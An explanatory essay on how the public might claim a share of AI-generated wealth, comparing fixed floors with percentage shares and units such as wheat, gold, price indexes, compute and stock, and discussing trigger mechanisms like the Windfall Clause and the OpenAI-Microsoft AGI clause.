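In a simplified world that produces 100 a year, machines do all the work, companies pay out everything they earn, and the public has no other income. The public could have a floor of 10, a tax-funded share of 10 per cent of output, or 10 per cent of the stock in every company. All three pay 10 at the start.

| | Output | Floor of 10 | 10% share | 10% of the stock |
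|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Boom | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slump | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Boom, but nine tenths of output escapes the tax base | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 to 1,000 |

With a floor, the owners carry the risk of a slump. If output falls from 100 to 50, the public still gets 10, while the owners' income falls from 90 to 40, a drop of more than half. With a share, both sides lose half their income. If output instead rises to 10,000, the floor still pays the public 10 and the owners keep 9,990.

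In the last row, stock pays more than the tax if the old companies have moved abroad, because their dividends still reach the public. If new companies have replaced them, the public owns a tenth of the old companies, which now produce a tenth of output, and it gets 100 from either the stock or the tax. A holding that automatically included new companies would avoid this, but someone would have to force those companies to hand over the stock.

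The floor looks safe in every row because the owners can always afford it. If output halved and nine tenths of it escaped tax, only 5 would be taxable, and the government couldn't pay the floor of 10 even by taking all of it.

Owners would also be tempted to default at different times, on a share in the boom and on a floor in the slump. Governments likewise tended to break oil contracts when prices were high. In the boom, the owners could gain 1,000 a year by breaking a promise of 10 per cent. Breaking the promise of a floor would gain them only 10, a thousandth of output, which they might not think worth the trouble. The floor is hardest to keep in the slump, when it takes a fifth of output.

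### A fixed income among much richer people

Someone living on the floor could eat as well during the boom as before and still lose access to land, because its supply is fixed. Suppose the public and the owners each spend the same fraction of their income on land. If the public's share of total income falls from a tenth to a thousandth, so does the share of land it can afford. People might have to leave the cities where they grew up, even though their groceries cost no more.

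The effect on politics could be similar. If both sides spent 1 per cent of their income on campaigns and lobbying, the owners would outspend the public nine to one at the start and 999 to one after the boom. If the public had a 10 per cent share, the ratio would stay at nine to one.

People would still have their votes. A vote works like a share, because each citizen keeps the same fraction of the total vote however rich anyone becomes. But the public would have to win elections against far better-funded opponents to defend its interests, including the floor. A floor therefore protects people's living standards better than it protects their ability to keep the floor.

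### How little a comfortable life might cost

Supporters of a floor reply that people's material wants are modest compared with what AI might produce. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for policies that people of almost any political view would find more attractive if AI far surpassed human abilities and raised growth rates, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. A reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, gives the example that 0.00001 per cent of GDP might be more than enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year.

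Paying 8 billion people $40,000 a year each would cost $320 trillion, nearly three times what the world now produces. For that to be 0.00001 per cent of output, the economy would have to become about 27 million times larger, which takes almost 25 doublings. But the argument also holds with far less growth, since after eight doublings the same income would cost about 1 per cent of output, a smaller share than many countries now spend on defence.

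A floor is also easier to agree on, which is much of the reason it is easier to sign early. An investor who expects a boom and one who expects AI to disappoint would disagree about what 10 per cent of future output is worth, but both could put a price on a floor. Socialists and libertarians may both accept that nobody should starve in a world of plenty. To set a floor, a parliament needs to know roughly what people need, which it can find out today, whereas to set a share it has to guess where the profits will be.

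But the parliament still has to choose an amount. If the world set aside a tenth of today's output, each person would get about $1,500 a year, which would transform the lives of the poorest but barely help anyone in a rich country. A floor of $40,000 for everyone is impossible now. A government that wanted to promise it would have to tie the amount to growth, which would make the floor partly a share.

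The people who pay would also prefer a floor, because in the boom it costs them a hundredth of what the share does, and that should make the public cautious.

### New Zealand's fish

New Zealand has tried both fixed quantities and percentages. On 1 October 1986 it gave boat owners and companies the right to catch a set number of tonnes of various fish species every year, for ever, and to sell that right. If officials later wanted a smaller catch, they would buy rights back at the market price. Mace and Sissenwine (1992), in *ITQs in New Zealand*, explain that officials expected fixed amounts to give the industry more certainty. They also thought their catch limits were cautious, so the government would have more rights to sell later.

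Officials first raised the yearly limit for hoki, a white fish, from 100,000 tonnes to 250,000 after a new survey, and the government sold or leased out rights to an extra 131,000 tonnes for NZ$53 million. The share of a company entitled to 10,000 tonnes fell from a tenth of the limit to a twenty-fifth, unless it paid for more. The survey later proved to have grossly overestimated the stock.

The total catch limit for orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, was too high. Scientists found the fish much less productive than they had believed. For the largest stock, the limit was three times even the most optimistic estimate of what boats could take in the long run. Buying back enough rights to correct this would have cost between NZ$60 million and NZ$150 million. The government had planned a fund for this, and a 1988 article described it as already existing, but the money from the fishing industry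 had gone to other things.

Parliament instead turned the fixed tonnages into percentages of whatever catch limit the minister set, from 1 April 1990. The fixed amounts, which were meant to last "in perpetuity", had lasted three and a half years. The limit for one orange roughy stock then fell from 12,000 tonnes to 1,900. A company with 1 per cent of that limit could catch 19 tonnes instead of 120, and the government didn't have to buy the other 101.

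The companies had accepted the change in return for compensation. The government had agreed to freeze its annual charges on fishing rights for five years and to pass the money on to companies whose catches it cut. But the species most likely to face large cuts also brought in most of that money, so deeper cuts left less for compensation. The industry sued for NZ$150 million, and the two sides settled out of court.

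Mace and Sissenwine call the fixed amounts a mistake and think a percentage is more practical when the total is uncertain and keeps changing. That doesn't settle the question for household incomes. The ten largest holders owned 80 per cent of the fishing rights within two years, and a large company can absorb a bad year in one species more easily than a family can absorb losing five sixths of its income.

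Percentages also gave the companies a reason to fight over the total catch limit. They kept opposing lower limits for orange roughy as evidence of a possible collapse grew, and the government postponed a planned series of cuts. If the public held a percentage of AI profits, the owners would likewise argue about what counted as profit.

### Where the income might go

A share is worth little if its base shrinks. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, try to work out which base would last. In their framework, producing anything takes physical capital, which includes chips and robots as well as ordinary machines and buildings, and instructions for using it, which come from people or from AI. Each is of limited use without more of the other. With the simplest numbers put in, their formula for output is

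Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/S),

where K is physical capital and S is instructions. With one unit of each, output is 1, and the owners of the capital get half the income if each input earns what it contributes. If AI makes instructions nine times as plentiful and the capital stays the same, output rises only to 1.8, and the owners of the capital get nine tenths of it.

In Korinek and Suh's modelling, wages hold up in the long run only if some essential tasks still need a person. If AI can do them all, the share of income going to wages falls towards zero. So does the share going to AI software, because more copies of a program can run on existing chips. Nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the chips, robots and other equipment.

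This would make some popular taxes much less useful than they look. A token tax charges for the use of AI models, usually by the amount of text they process. It could reduce inequality at first, because very few people own AI companies, but its base would shrink as software earned less. Land can't be moved abroad to escape a tax, but natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 per cent of income today, and it may be a long time before they earn much more. Consumption taxes would work until AI systems used a large part of output for purposes other than supplying people.

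Growiec and colleagues therefore expect only claims on capital, or on the income it earns, to reduce inequality lastingly. Universal basic capital would do this, and so would a basic income funded by a tax on capital, as long as it rises with capital income. A basic income of a fixed amount of money would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. Growiec and colleagues see a proposal from the AI Futures Project as equivalent to the tax-funded basic income. Governments would cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax, because they would have to pay before building anything.

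That verdict on fixed payments depends on what the payments are meant to do. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by how widely incomes spread around the average, and a fixed sum shrinks relative to the average as the economy grows. A floor could end poverty and still leave inequality high by this measure.

The prediction about software is also uncertain because it assumes that AI services will become cheap. If one company owned the only good model, it could keep charging a high price, and a public with claims only on hardware would miss those profits. A public fund would be safer holding stock in both AI companies, which would pay out in that case, and data centre owners, which would pay out if AI services became cheap. Growiec and colleagues also assume that AI systems act as people want, and their framework gives no dates or amounts.

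### Being paid and being an owner

In theory, a tax on capital can give people the same income as owning part of the capital. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to work less well in practice. The owners would still hold the assets, so every year they would have a reason to hide the assets' value, move them abroad, or lobby for the public's payments to grow more slowly than profits. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate basic capital, or it would lose its effect on inequality. Russia's vouchers illustrate the risk of letting people sell.

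Trammell and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, rank the schemes by how much control over capital they give people. From least to most control, the schemes are philanthropy, basic income, a sovereign wealth fund, universal basic capital, and universal basic capital with shut-down switches. They leave aside how much money each scheme hands out, so a basic income would rank the same whether it was a floor or a share.

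The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho note that a democratically run fund voting a large block of stock might influence companies more than citizens voting small holdings separately would, and that some stock carries no votes. The fund's advantage would disappear if the government running it stopped answering to voters.

Trammell and Ho give some reasons why a government might not leave people to buy control themselves with a basic income. People who grew up able to earn a living may save too little for a world where they can't. Widely spread ownership may also protect people other than the owners, because in an economy of self-replicating drones a few very rich people could use their wealth to dominate everybody else. A state can also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

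*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) relies more on ordinary stock purchases. Companies developing AGI would sell stock to people, funds and governments worldwide. Bostrom thinks existing property law may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI, and that powerful shareholders would have a personal interest in defending it. That defence would also protect small investors' stock. Spreading data centres across several countries would let other governments seize some of them if the United States broke its commitments.

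Bostrom's proposal would give people a chance to buy a claim, not an entitlement to one. He puts the Gini coefficient of global wealth at about 0.89, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. He accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could hold stock for them. He also replies that the alternatives may be worse. If the United States nationalised AGI and shared it equally among Americans, he calculates that the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because some 96 per cent of humanity would have no share.

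Bostrom also wants governments to pledge that they won't nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. If a government later taxed the companies to fund a public share, the owners could challenge the tax as confiscatory. A country that wanted both his model and a public share would have to acquire stock before making the pledge, or write the tax into it.

### Pairing a floor with a share

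Since a floor fails people in a boom and a share fails them in a slump, a government could promise some of each. OpenAI's April policy paper has a version of this, with a public fund alongside support that starts automatically in hard times. The simplest rule is to pay whichever is larger. Another is to pay a smaller floor plus a smaller share. These are the results in the same four cases.

| | 10 or 10%, whichever is larger | 5 plus 5% | 9 plus 1% |
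|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Boom | 1,000 | 505 | 109 |
| Slump | 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Boom, but nine tenths of output escapes the tax base | 100 | 55 | 19 |

The first column is best for the public in every row and worst for the owners, who carry both risks. The third might be the easiest to get the owners to sign. In the boom, it pays the public more than ten times as much as a floor of 10, but the public's fraction of total income still falls from a tenth to about a hundredth.

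In a package that combines a share with a floor, the share costs the owners far more. If the boom and the slump are equally likely, a 10 per cent share costs them 502.5 a year on average, and adding a guarantee of at least 10 raises that to 505. If the owners had already promised a floor of 10, adding the share would cost them another 495.

A package would be safer if the floor and the share drew on different sources, because if both depended on taxing AI companies, both would fail if the companies left. A government could pay for the floor with taxes on land and energy use, which are hard to move, and hold the share as stock in companies around the world. It could also save in good years. The whichever-is-larger rule needs an extra 5 a year in the slump, so setting aside 50 from a single boom year would cover ten years of slump, provided the boom came first.

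The difference in cost also affects whether people should use their leverage to get the floor or the share first. If the owners of AI become enormously rich and stay even slightly generous, people could probably get a floor later, when it would cost the owners almost nothing. A share would still cost the owners a tenth of everything, so people who trust them to stay generous should press for the share now. People who don't should secure the floor first, because without it they could lose the means to live.

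## In what unit should a claim be measured so that it keeps its meaning?

A floor and a share both need a unit. A law that promises every adult 1,500 a month uses money as the unit, and one that promises a month's groceries uses goods. The choice of unit can matter more than the amount promised, because if the unit loses its value, a government can pay everything it owes and still leave people with very little.

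### Rents paid in wheat

In the sixteenth century, Oxford and Cambridge colleges lived largely on farm rents, and silver from American mines was pushing up prices. In 1576 Parliament ordered that a third of the rent on college leases be set in grain. The House of Commons journal shows that the bill also covered the schools at Eton and Winchester. According to *Prices and Wages in England*, the law converted the old rents into wheat at 6 shillings and 8 pence a quarter (roughly 220 kilograms). Tenants who didn't deliver the grain had to pay what it sold for at market just before the rent was due.

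A farm with a rent of £6, for example, would owe £4 in cash and 6 quarters of wheat in place of the other £2. If the price of wheat quadrupled, the wheat would be worth £8.

| How the £6 rent is fixed | Rent after wheat quadruples | Wheat it buys, compared with 1576 |
|---|---|---|
| All in money | £6 | 25% |
| One third in wheat | £12 | 50% |
| All in wheat | £24 | 100% |

Adam Smith reported in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the third of the rents fixed in grain was bringing in nearly twice as much as the two thirds fixed in money, so the money rents had sunk to almost a quarter of their old value. English coins contained about as much silver as before, but silver had lost value. In Scotland and France, rulers had also put less silver in the coins, and some old rents had shrunk almost to nothing.

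Grain was a poor unit over short periods because, as Smith noted, its price could double from one year to the next, while the value of silver hardly moved. About a century after he wrote, grain also became a poor unit over long periods. American farming improved, railways and steamships brought cheap wheat from the prairies, and the English price fell from around 50 shillings a quarter in the 1870s to under 23 in 1894. A landlord whose rent was paid in wheat lost over half his income.

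### Promises in gold

American lenders tried to protect themselves with gold clauses, which entitled them to repayment in gold coin of a fixed weight or its equivalent. By 1933 these clauses covered roughly $100 billion of public and private debt. That June Congress cancelled them, and in January 1934 the government raised the price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Without the cancellation, a borrower who owed $10,000 under a gold clause would then have owed about $16,930.

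The Supreme Court let the cancellation stand in 1935, by five votes to four. In one of the cases, a government bondholder asked for the extra money. The court agreed that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise, but awarded him nothing because he hadn't shown that his dollars bought less than before.

Gold had kept its value, but borrowers' incomes hadn't risen with its price, so enforcing the gold clauses would have bankrupted many of them. The government, one of the largest debtors, also had the power to cancel the unit. As with oil contracts, the payers had the strongest motive to escape the promise when it became expensive.

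### Prices or wages?

Most modern governments adjust pensions by an index, a published measure of how prices or wages have changed. Britain used to raise its basic state pension at least in line with average earnings. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government tied it to prices instead, to cut spending, as Stapleton writes in *The 1980s pensions legacy*.

Pensioners would hardly have noticed the loss of the earnings link at first. According to ministers' figures in Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, the pension was 23.2 per cent of average earnings in 1979 and 23.1 per cent in 1982, but 17.7 per cent by 1993. In April 2002 a single pensioner received £75.50 a week and would have received £105.70 with the link, according to Hansard (2002). That gap arose from earnings growing only about 1.5 per cent a year faster than the pension.

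The gap today is about the same. *Average earnings figures suggest £500pa state pension rise next April* (2026), by the pension consultants LCP, puts annual growth at 4.1 per cent for pay and 2.6 per cent for prices. Suppose those rates continue, and a pension starts at a quarter of average pay.

| Years from now | Average pay | Pension tied to prices | As a percentage of pay | Pension tied to pay |
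|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 25 |
| 10 | 149 | 32 | 22% | 37 |
| 20 | 223 | 42 | 19% | 56 |
| 40 | 499 | 70 | 14% | 125 |

After 40 years, the price-linked pension buys exactly what it did at the start, while average pay buys nearly 80 per cent more. Both pensions have worked as intended, since the price link is meant to maintain a fixed standard of living and the earnings link a fixed position relative to people in work.

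British governments defended the price link by pointing to pensioners' other income. A minister quoted in Hansard (1990) said that pensioners' average total income had risen by 23 per cent after inflation between 1979 and 1986, and another in Hansard (2000) said that nobody was expected to live on the basic pension alone. The defence is reasonable where most pensioners also have savings or a company pension, but it would not hold for people who had lost their wages and had only the guaranteed payment.

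### When the basket goes out of date

A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services, weighted by what households buy. It works well when prices move roughly together, but AI might make some things nearly free and others very expensive. If pay rises steeply for the tasks that still need people, nursing or teaching by a person could become a luxury.

Suppose that the price of machine-made goods falls by 90 per cent, rents triple, and the price of care provided by people doubles. The table compares the basket used to calculate the index with the spending of a poorer household that rents.

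| | Basket in the index | Poorer household |
|---|---|---|
| Goods made by machines | 70 | 50 |
| Rent | 20 | 30 |
| Care by people | 10 | 20 |
| Total before | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the same things afterwards | 87 | 135 |

The index falls by 13 per cent, so an indexed payment of 100 drops to 87, but the poorer household's rent alone is now 90. The household could move to a smaller home and buy more of the cheap goods, so it might manage on less than 135, but a government using the index would still conclude that its living costs had fallen. Most official indexes also give more weight to rich households, because statisticians set the weights by total spending.

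New goods are a different problem because they have no earlier price to compare with. American statisticians added mobile phones to their consumer price index only in 1998, about 15 years after the phones first went on sale, and so missed the years when they became much cheaper. Such delays overstate inflation, which slightly favours anyone with an indexed income. But a new product can also become a necessity. An income that bought only what a family had in 1980 would not cover an internet connection, which people now need to apply for jobs and deal with their bank.

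### Eight units compared

Any unit for measuring a claim on AI wealth would fail in some possible future, and someone could influence its value.

| Unit | It becomes nearly worthless if | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Prices soar | The government that issues the money |
| A price index | The basket leaves out what people now need most | Ministers who choose the index |
| Wages | Machines do the work and pay collapses | Employers, by replacing wages with other rewards |
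| A percentage of output | Most production moves abroad or goes uncounted | Companies, by choosing where to report production |
| Specified goods and services | Nobody needs those goods any more | The provider, by lowering the quality |
| Computing power | A fixed amount becomes trivial | AI companies and data centre owners |
| Company stock | Other companies earn the profits | Directors and controlling shareholders |
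| Land or energy | Energy becomes almost free, or nobody wants to live on that land | Planning authorities and electricity suppliers |

Smith thought that human labour was the only unit whose value never changed, because an hour of work always takes the same effort from the worker. Wages were a sensible measure in an economy where people did nearly all the work, but if people do very little of it, linking the payment to earnings could cut it just as they come to depend on it.

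A claim tied to average pay could also rise while total wages fall. Suppose five workers earn 100 each and five earn 20, so average pay is 60. If machines replace the five on low pay, average pay rises to 100, although total wages fall from 600 to 500. Ministers can also choose which earnings to count. In 1979 the same British pension was worth 20.4 per cent of men's average earnings, according to Hansard (1994), and 27 per cent of the average industrial wage.

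A claim set as a percentage of output would rise automatically with the economy, but its value would depend on what statisticians count as output. Ireland's economy officially grew by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper. Irish citizens with a claim on 10 per cent of output would have been owed about a quarter more, although most of the extra production wasn't Irish in any ordinary sense. Free AI services would have the opposite effect, because official output largely leaves them out.

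A claim to specified goods stays useful when prices rise, and a government can sometimes supply those goods for less than people would pay themselves. Rajan (2026) argues in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, a blog post critical of basic income, that Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, negotiates lower prices than a patient paying cash would get. But a right to the medical treatments available in 2027 would be inadequate in 2050. A law could promise treatment as good as most people get, though courts would then have to decide what that means.

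Land can't move abroad, and meters already measure electricity use. But Growiec and colleagues report that the value of land is sometimes hard to separate from the value of what is built on it, so owners could understate the part that belongs to the public. A claim to a fixed number of kilowatt-hours would be valuable if data centres were competing for power and worth little if fusion or solar energy became very cheap.

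### A slice of GPT-7

In May 2024 Sam Altman suggested computing power as the unit, an idea that Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) calls "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. He gave no further details, according to TechSpot. By May 2026, according to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), he no longer thought fixed cash payments were enough on their own and preferred universal basic compute or public wealth funds.

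The choice of unit can greatly affect what a claim is worth. A claim could be set as a number of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure and price their services. According to Tom's Hardware, one software team used 603 billion tokens in a month at a cost of $1.3 million, or about $2.16 per million. At that price, a right to 100 million tokens a month would be worth $216. But Altman has written, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If he is right, the same tokens would sell for about 22 cents after three years.

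The tokens would still do the same work, so someone who used them for a child's tutoring would lose nothing, but someone who sold them to buy food would lose almost everything. The allowance would also fall far behind what other people used. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest user now uses 100 billion tokens a month, up from about 100,000 more than six years ago. Anyone promised a fixed allowance equal to the heaviest user's back then would now have a millionth of what the heaviest user uses.

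A claim to a fixed amount of time on a particular type of chip would have the same weakness. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to leading AI models doubles every six months. At that pace, a fixed claim equal to 1 per cent of the total today would equal about 0.001 per cent in five years.

A percentage of all computing capacity would avoid this. It also fits the prediction by Growiec and colleagues that hardware will keep earning income after software has become cheap. Holders of such a claim would still depend on whoever ran the machines, who could give them slow service or old models. Growiec and colleagues think the price of AI services is easier to manipulate than the rent on physical equipment. In some mining towns, companies used to pay workers in tokens that only the company's own shop accepted, at prices the company set. A payment in OpenAI's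 computing power would carry a similar risk.

The company would have the most reason to shortchange people when computing power was scarce. According to ITC.ua's Ukrainian news report *ШІ включатимуть у комунальні послуги, як газ та воду* (2026), Altman has said that if OpenAI can't build enough capacity, the price will become very high or it won't be able to meet demand. Access could then go mainly to rich people, or governments might have to ration it. People's slices would be worth the most then, so the company would save the most by not delivering them.

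### Shares in a company

A fixed number of company shares can lose its meaning in a similar way. In October, Elon Musk pledged American children one share each in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. The price reached about $225 soon after SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Distribute a Financial Gift* (2026), and was $146 just before the pledge. IBTimes UK's *Musk Said His Kids Wouldn't Automatically Get Company Shares* (2026) points out that the gift's value will depend on the price when he hands the shares over. After that, the company could dilute each child's stake by issuing new shares.

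Anthropic has chosen a percentage that can grow. In October 2026 it announced a public benefit fund that will receive 5 per cent of its shares if shareholders approve. The Pulse of NH's *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* reports that Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

There are two ways to read that rule. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline. If each step is a 50 per cent increase on the previous step, the company has passed five steps and the fund could hold 15 per cent. If each step is an increase of half the baseline, it has passed 18 steps and the fund could hold 41 per cent. A law that gave citizens a claim like this would have to specify in advance which reading applies, because at that size the difference would be worth trillions of dollars.

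### Mixing units, or choosing between them

Since nobody knows which unit will fail, a claim could combine several. The 1576 law in effect did this, and the third of the rent set in grain preserved half of the rent's value. A mixture protects people only if its parts don't fail together. In 1836 Parliament converted tithes, the payments due to the Church from farmland, into sums that followed the seven-year average price of wheat, barley and oats. The averaging smoothed out bad harvests, but imports made all three grains cheaper, and by 1901 the payments had fallen to about two thirds of their starting value.

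A claim could instead let people choose the best unit later. Suppose one of three units (AI company stock, computing capacity or land) will become worth 900 and the other two will become worth 30, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. Someone who picks one unit today gets 320 on average but has a two in three chance of getting 30. A claim split equally between the three always pays 320. A right to choose afterwards always pays 900.

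However, the right to choose costs the payers 900 instead of 320, so they would presumably agree only to a smaller claim. At the same cost as the mixture, the claim would be about 36 per cent as large and would also pay 320 in every future, so in this example it would give no better protection. Its advantage is that people with different needs can choose different things. A family that owns its home may want care for a disabled child, while a young tenant may want help with the rent.

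Choosing the highest of several measures each year can also have a ratchet effect. Britain now raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, price inflation and 2.5 per cent, a rule called the triple lock. Suppose prices rise by 8 per cent in one year while pay stands still, and the next year pay catches up while prices stand still. Prices and pay have each risen by 8 per cent over the two years, but the pension has risen by 16.6 per cent. Comparing the total rise since a fixed starting date, instead of each year's rise, would remove the ratchet.

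The House of Commons Library explains that the government has suspended the rule once, in 2022/23, because the pandemic had made earnings growth volatile. Pay appeared to have risen by more than 8 per cent, largely because workers were returning to full pay, so ministers instead raised the pension by 3.1 per cent, in line with prices.

The triple lock is at least easy to check. A pensioner can compare three published numbers with her payment, and she will notice if ministers abandon the rule. Few people could check a payment that depended on eight differently weighted units, and those who most need protection would find it hardest. A government could then reduce the payment by adjusting a weight hardly anyone had heard of.

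A public fund that owned the assets would avoid some of this, because nobody would have to calculate an index. Growiec and colleagues point out that payments from capital rise with the capital. The fund could hold stock, data centres and land, and publish its holdings. Its income would still fluctuate from year to year, as the colleges' grain rents did, and people who lived on it would need a guaranteed minimum that covered rent and care as well as groceries.

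## Can a commitment be written now and take effect at a milestone?

A guaranteed minimum that covers rent and care would be very expensive today, and most adults don't yet need it. A parliament could pass a law now that starts payments only after a measurable event, such as employment falling below a set level.

A promise that takes effect at a milestone is cheap to make while the milestone looks remote. Suppose a company agrees to pay the public $100 billion if it ever earns $1 trillion in a year. Directors who put the chance at one in a hundred will value that promise at about $1 billion. If they are asked once the chance has risen to one in two, they will value it at $50 billion and fight it. The two sides don't have to agree on the odds, because a worker who expects the event and a director who doesn't can both be happy to sign. They can also make an agreement that depends on AI replacing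 most workers without forecasting whether it will, as long as someone describes in advance what that would look like in the statistics.

### Three promises that wait for an event

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The amount owed depends on a company's profit as a share of world output, with a higher rate on each successive slice, as in an income tax.

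| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20 per cent on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

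O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million for a company with a 1 per cent chance of reaching that point, even if it then had to pay the full sum every year for ever. They discounted future payments at roughly 10 per cent a year; at exactly 10 per cent, the figure is nearer $1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash, in the same dollars. The expected cost matters legally because American courts judge a gift by what directors could expect when they made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

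Campaigners can persuade companies to adopt the clause one at a time, without winning an election, and the money can cross borders. But the clause's thresholds are very high. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company that earned $1 trillion this year would owe $8.8 billion, or about a dollar for each person on Earth. The brackets also apply to each company separately. If the $5 trillion company in the example split into ten equal ones, each would owe $2.32 billion, and the total would drop from $488 billion to $23 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about such loopholes. A contract could treat companies with the same owners as one, but it would still collect very little from ten rivals with different owners.

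In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposes that people buy protection in advance against a defined event. The event might be that the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who are working or looking for work) falls from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years, before a set date. Someone buys units in worldwide funds of shares, bonds and property, and splits each unit into two tickets. One becomes the unit if the event happens, and the other becomes the unit if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost the same as the unit, so if a unit costs $100 and the first ticket $5, the second costs $95. Workers buy the first kind. Investors who think a collapse in jobs is unlikely buy the second, and if the event doesn't happen they earn a slightly better return than the fund alone would have given them.

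No company or government has to keep a promise here, because the assets already exist and only their owner changes. Workers could also sell their tickets as soon as the event looked likely, so people who lost their jobs early would get something before the threshold was reached. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but at those odds $300 buys a single payment of one year's wage. To replace the wage every year at a 4 per cent return, a worker would need $750,000, and insuring that would cost $7,500 a year, a quarter of the wage.

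OpenAI's version depends on a government. Its April 2026 paper, summarised in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, proposes cash, training and wage insurance (a top-up for people who have to take worse-paid work) that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". Quartz explains that Congress wouldn't need to pass a new law each time, and that the extra help would wind down as the labour market recovered. *Policy Analysis*, an online critique, criticises OpenAI for not specifying who would define the measures.

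None of the three appears to be in use. Hanson writes that he has known many people who say they are very worried about AI but hasn't yet persuaded any of them to set up his scheme. No AI company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to its paper and had got only as far as reviewing grant applicants, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only after severe disruption. If so, Congress would pass the trigger after the event meant to set it off. The closest thing to a signed AI trigger may be the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold.

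### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

A trigger has several parts, and each can fail. Someone has to choose a measure and a threshold, someone has to judge whether the threshold has been passed, and someone has to pay, preferably from money already set aside. Microsoft and OpenAI had trouble with the threshold and the judge.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract dispute. According to a report cited in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum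 profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion threshold gave OpenAI and Microsoft a number, but it measured OpenAI's earnings rather than what AI could do. An AI system could replace millions of workers and still earn OpenAI much less than that if competition kept prices low. OpenAI would also decide when to declare AGI, although it stood to gain by ending Microsoft's rights.

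Microsoft (2025) announced a fix that October, in the agreement in which it backed OpenAI's restructuring. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. But Microsoft also secured the use of OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not AGI came first, so much less depended on the panel's decision. In April 2026 the companies removed most of what still depended on that decision. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap.

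Microsoft accepted the condition when AGI looked distant and negotiated it away as AI improved, though AGI wasn't the only reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the April talks began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Both companies gained something from the change. The public, which might have benefited if AGI had stayed outside a commercial licence, wasn't a party to the contract and couldn't object.

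### A debtor that calculated its own growth

Argentina defaulted on $95 billion of debt in 2001. According to Cockerill (2020), in *Palladian v Republic of Argentina*, its later settlements gave creditors 25 to 35 per cent of what it owed them. The creditors also received securities that would pay out if the economy's growth and size both exceeded the levels scheduled in the contract. Argentina's own statisticians calculated the growth.

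The economy looked likely to pass the test for 2013, which would have cost the government several billion euros. In March 2014, Argentina stopped publishing the old series of figures and announced growth just below the threshold, according to City AM's *UK Supreme Court rejects hearing of Argentina's £1bn bond case*. It reported 3.0 per cent, and the securities required about 3.2. Updating the prices used to measure output is normal, and the International Monetary Fund had been pressing Argentina to improve its statistics. But the contract specified an adjustment for such a change, and Argentina didn't make it.

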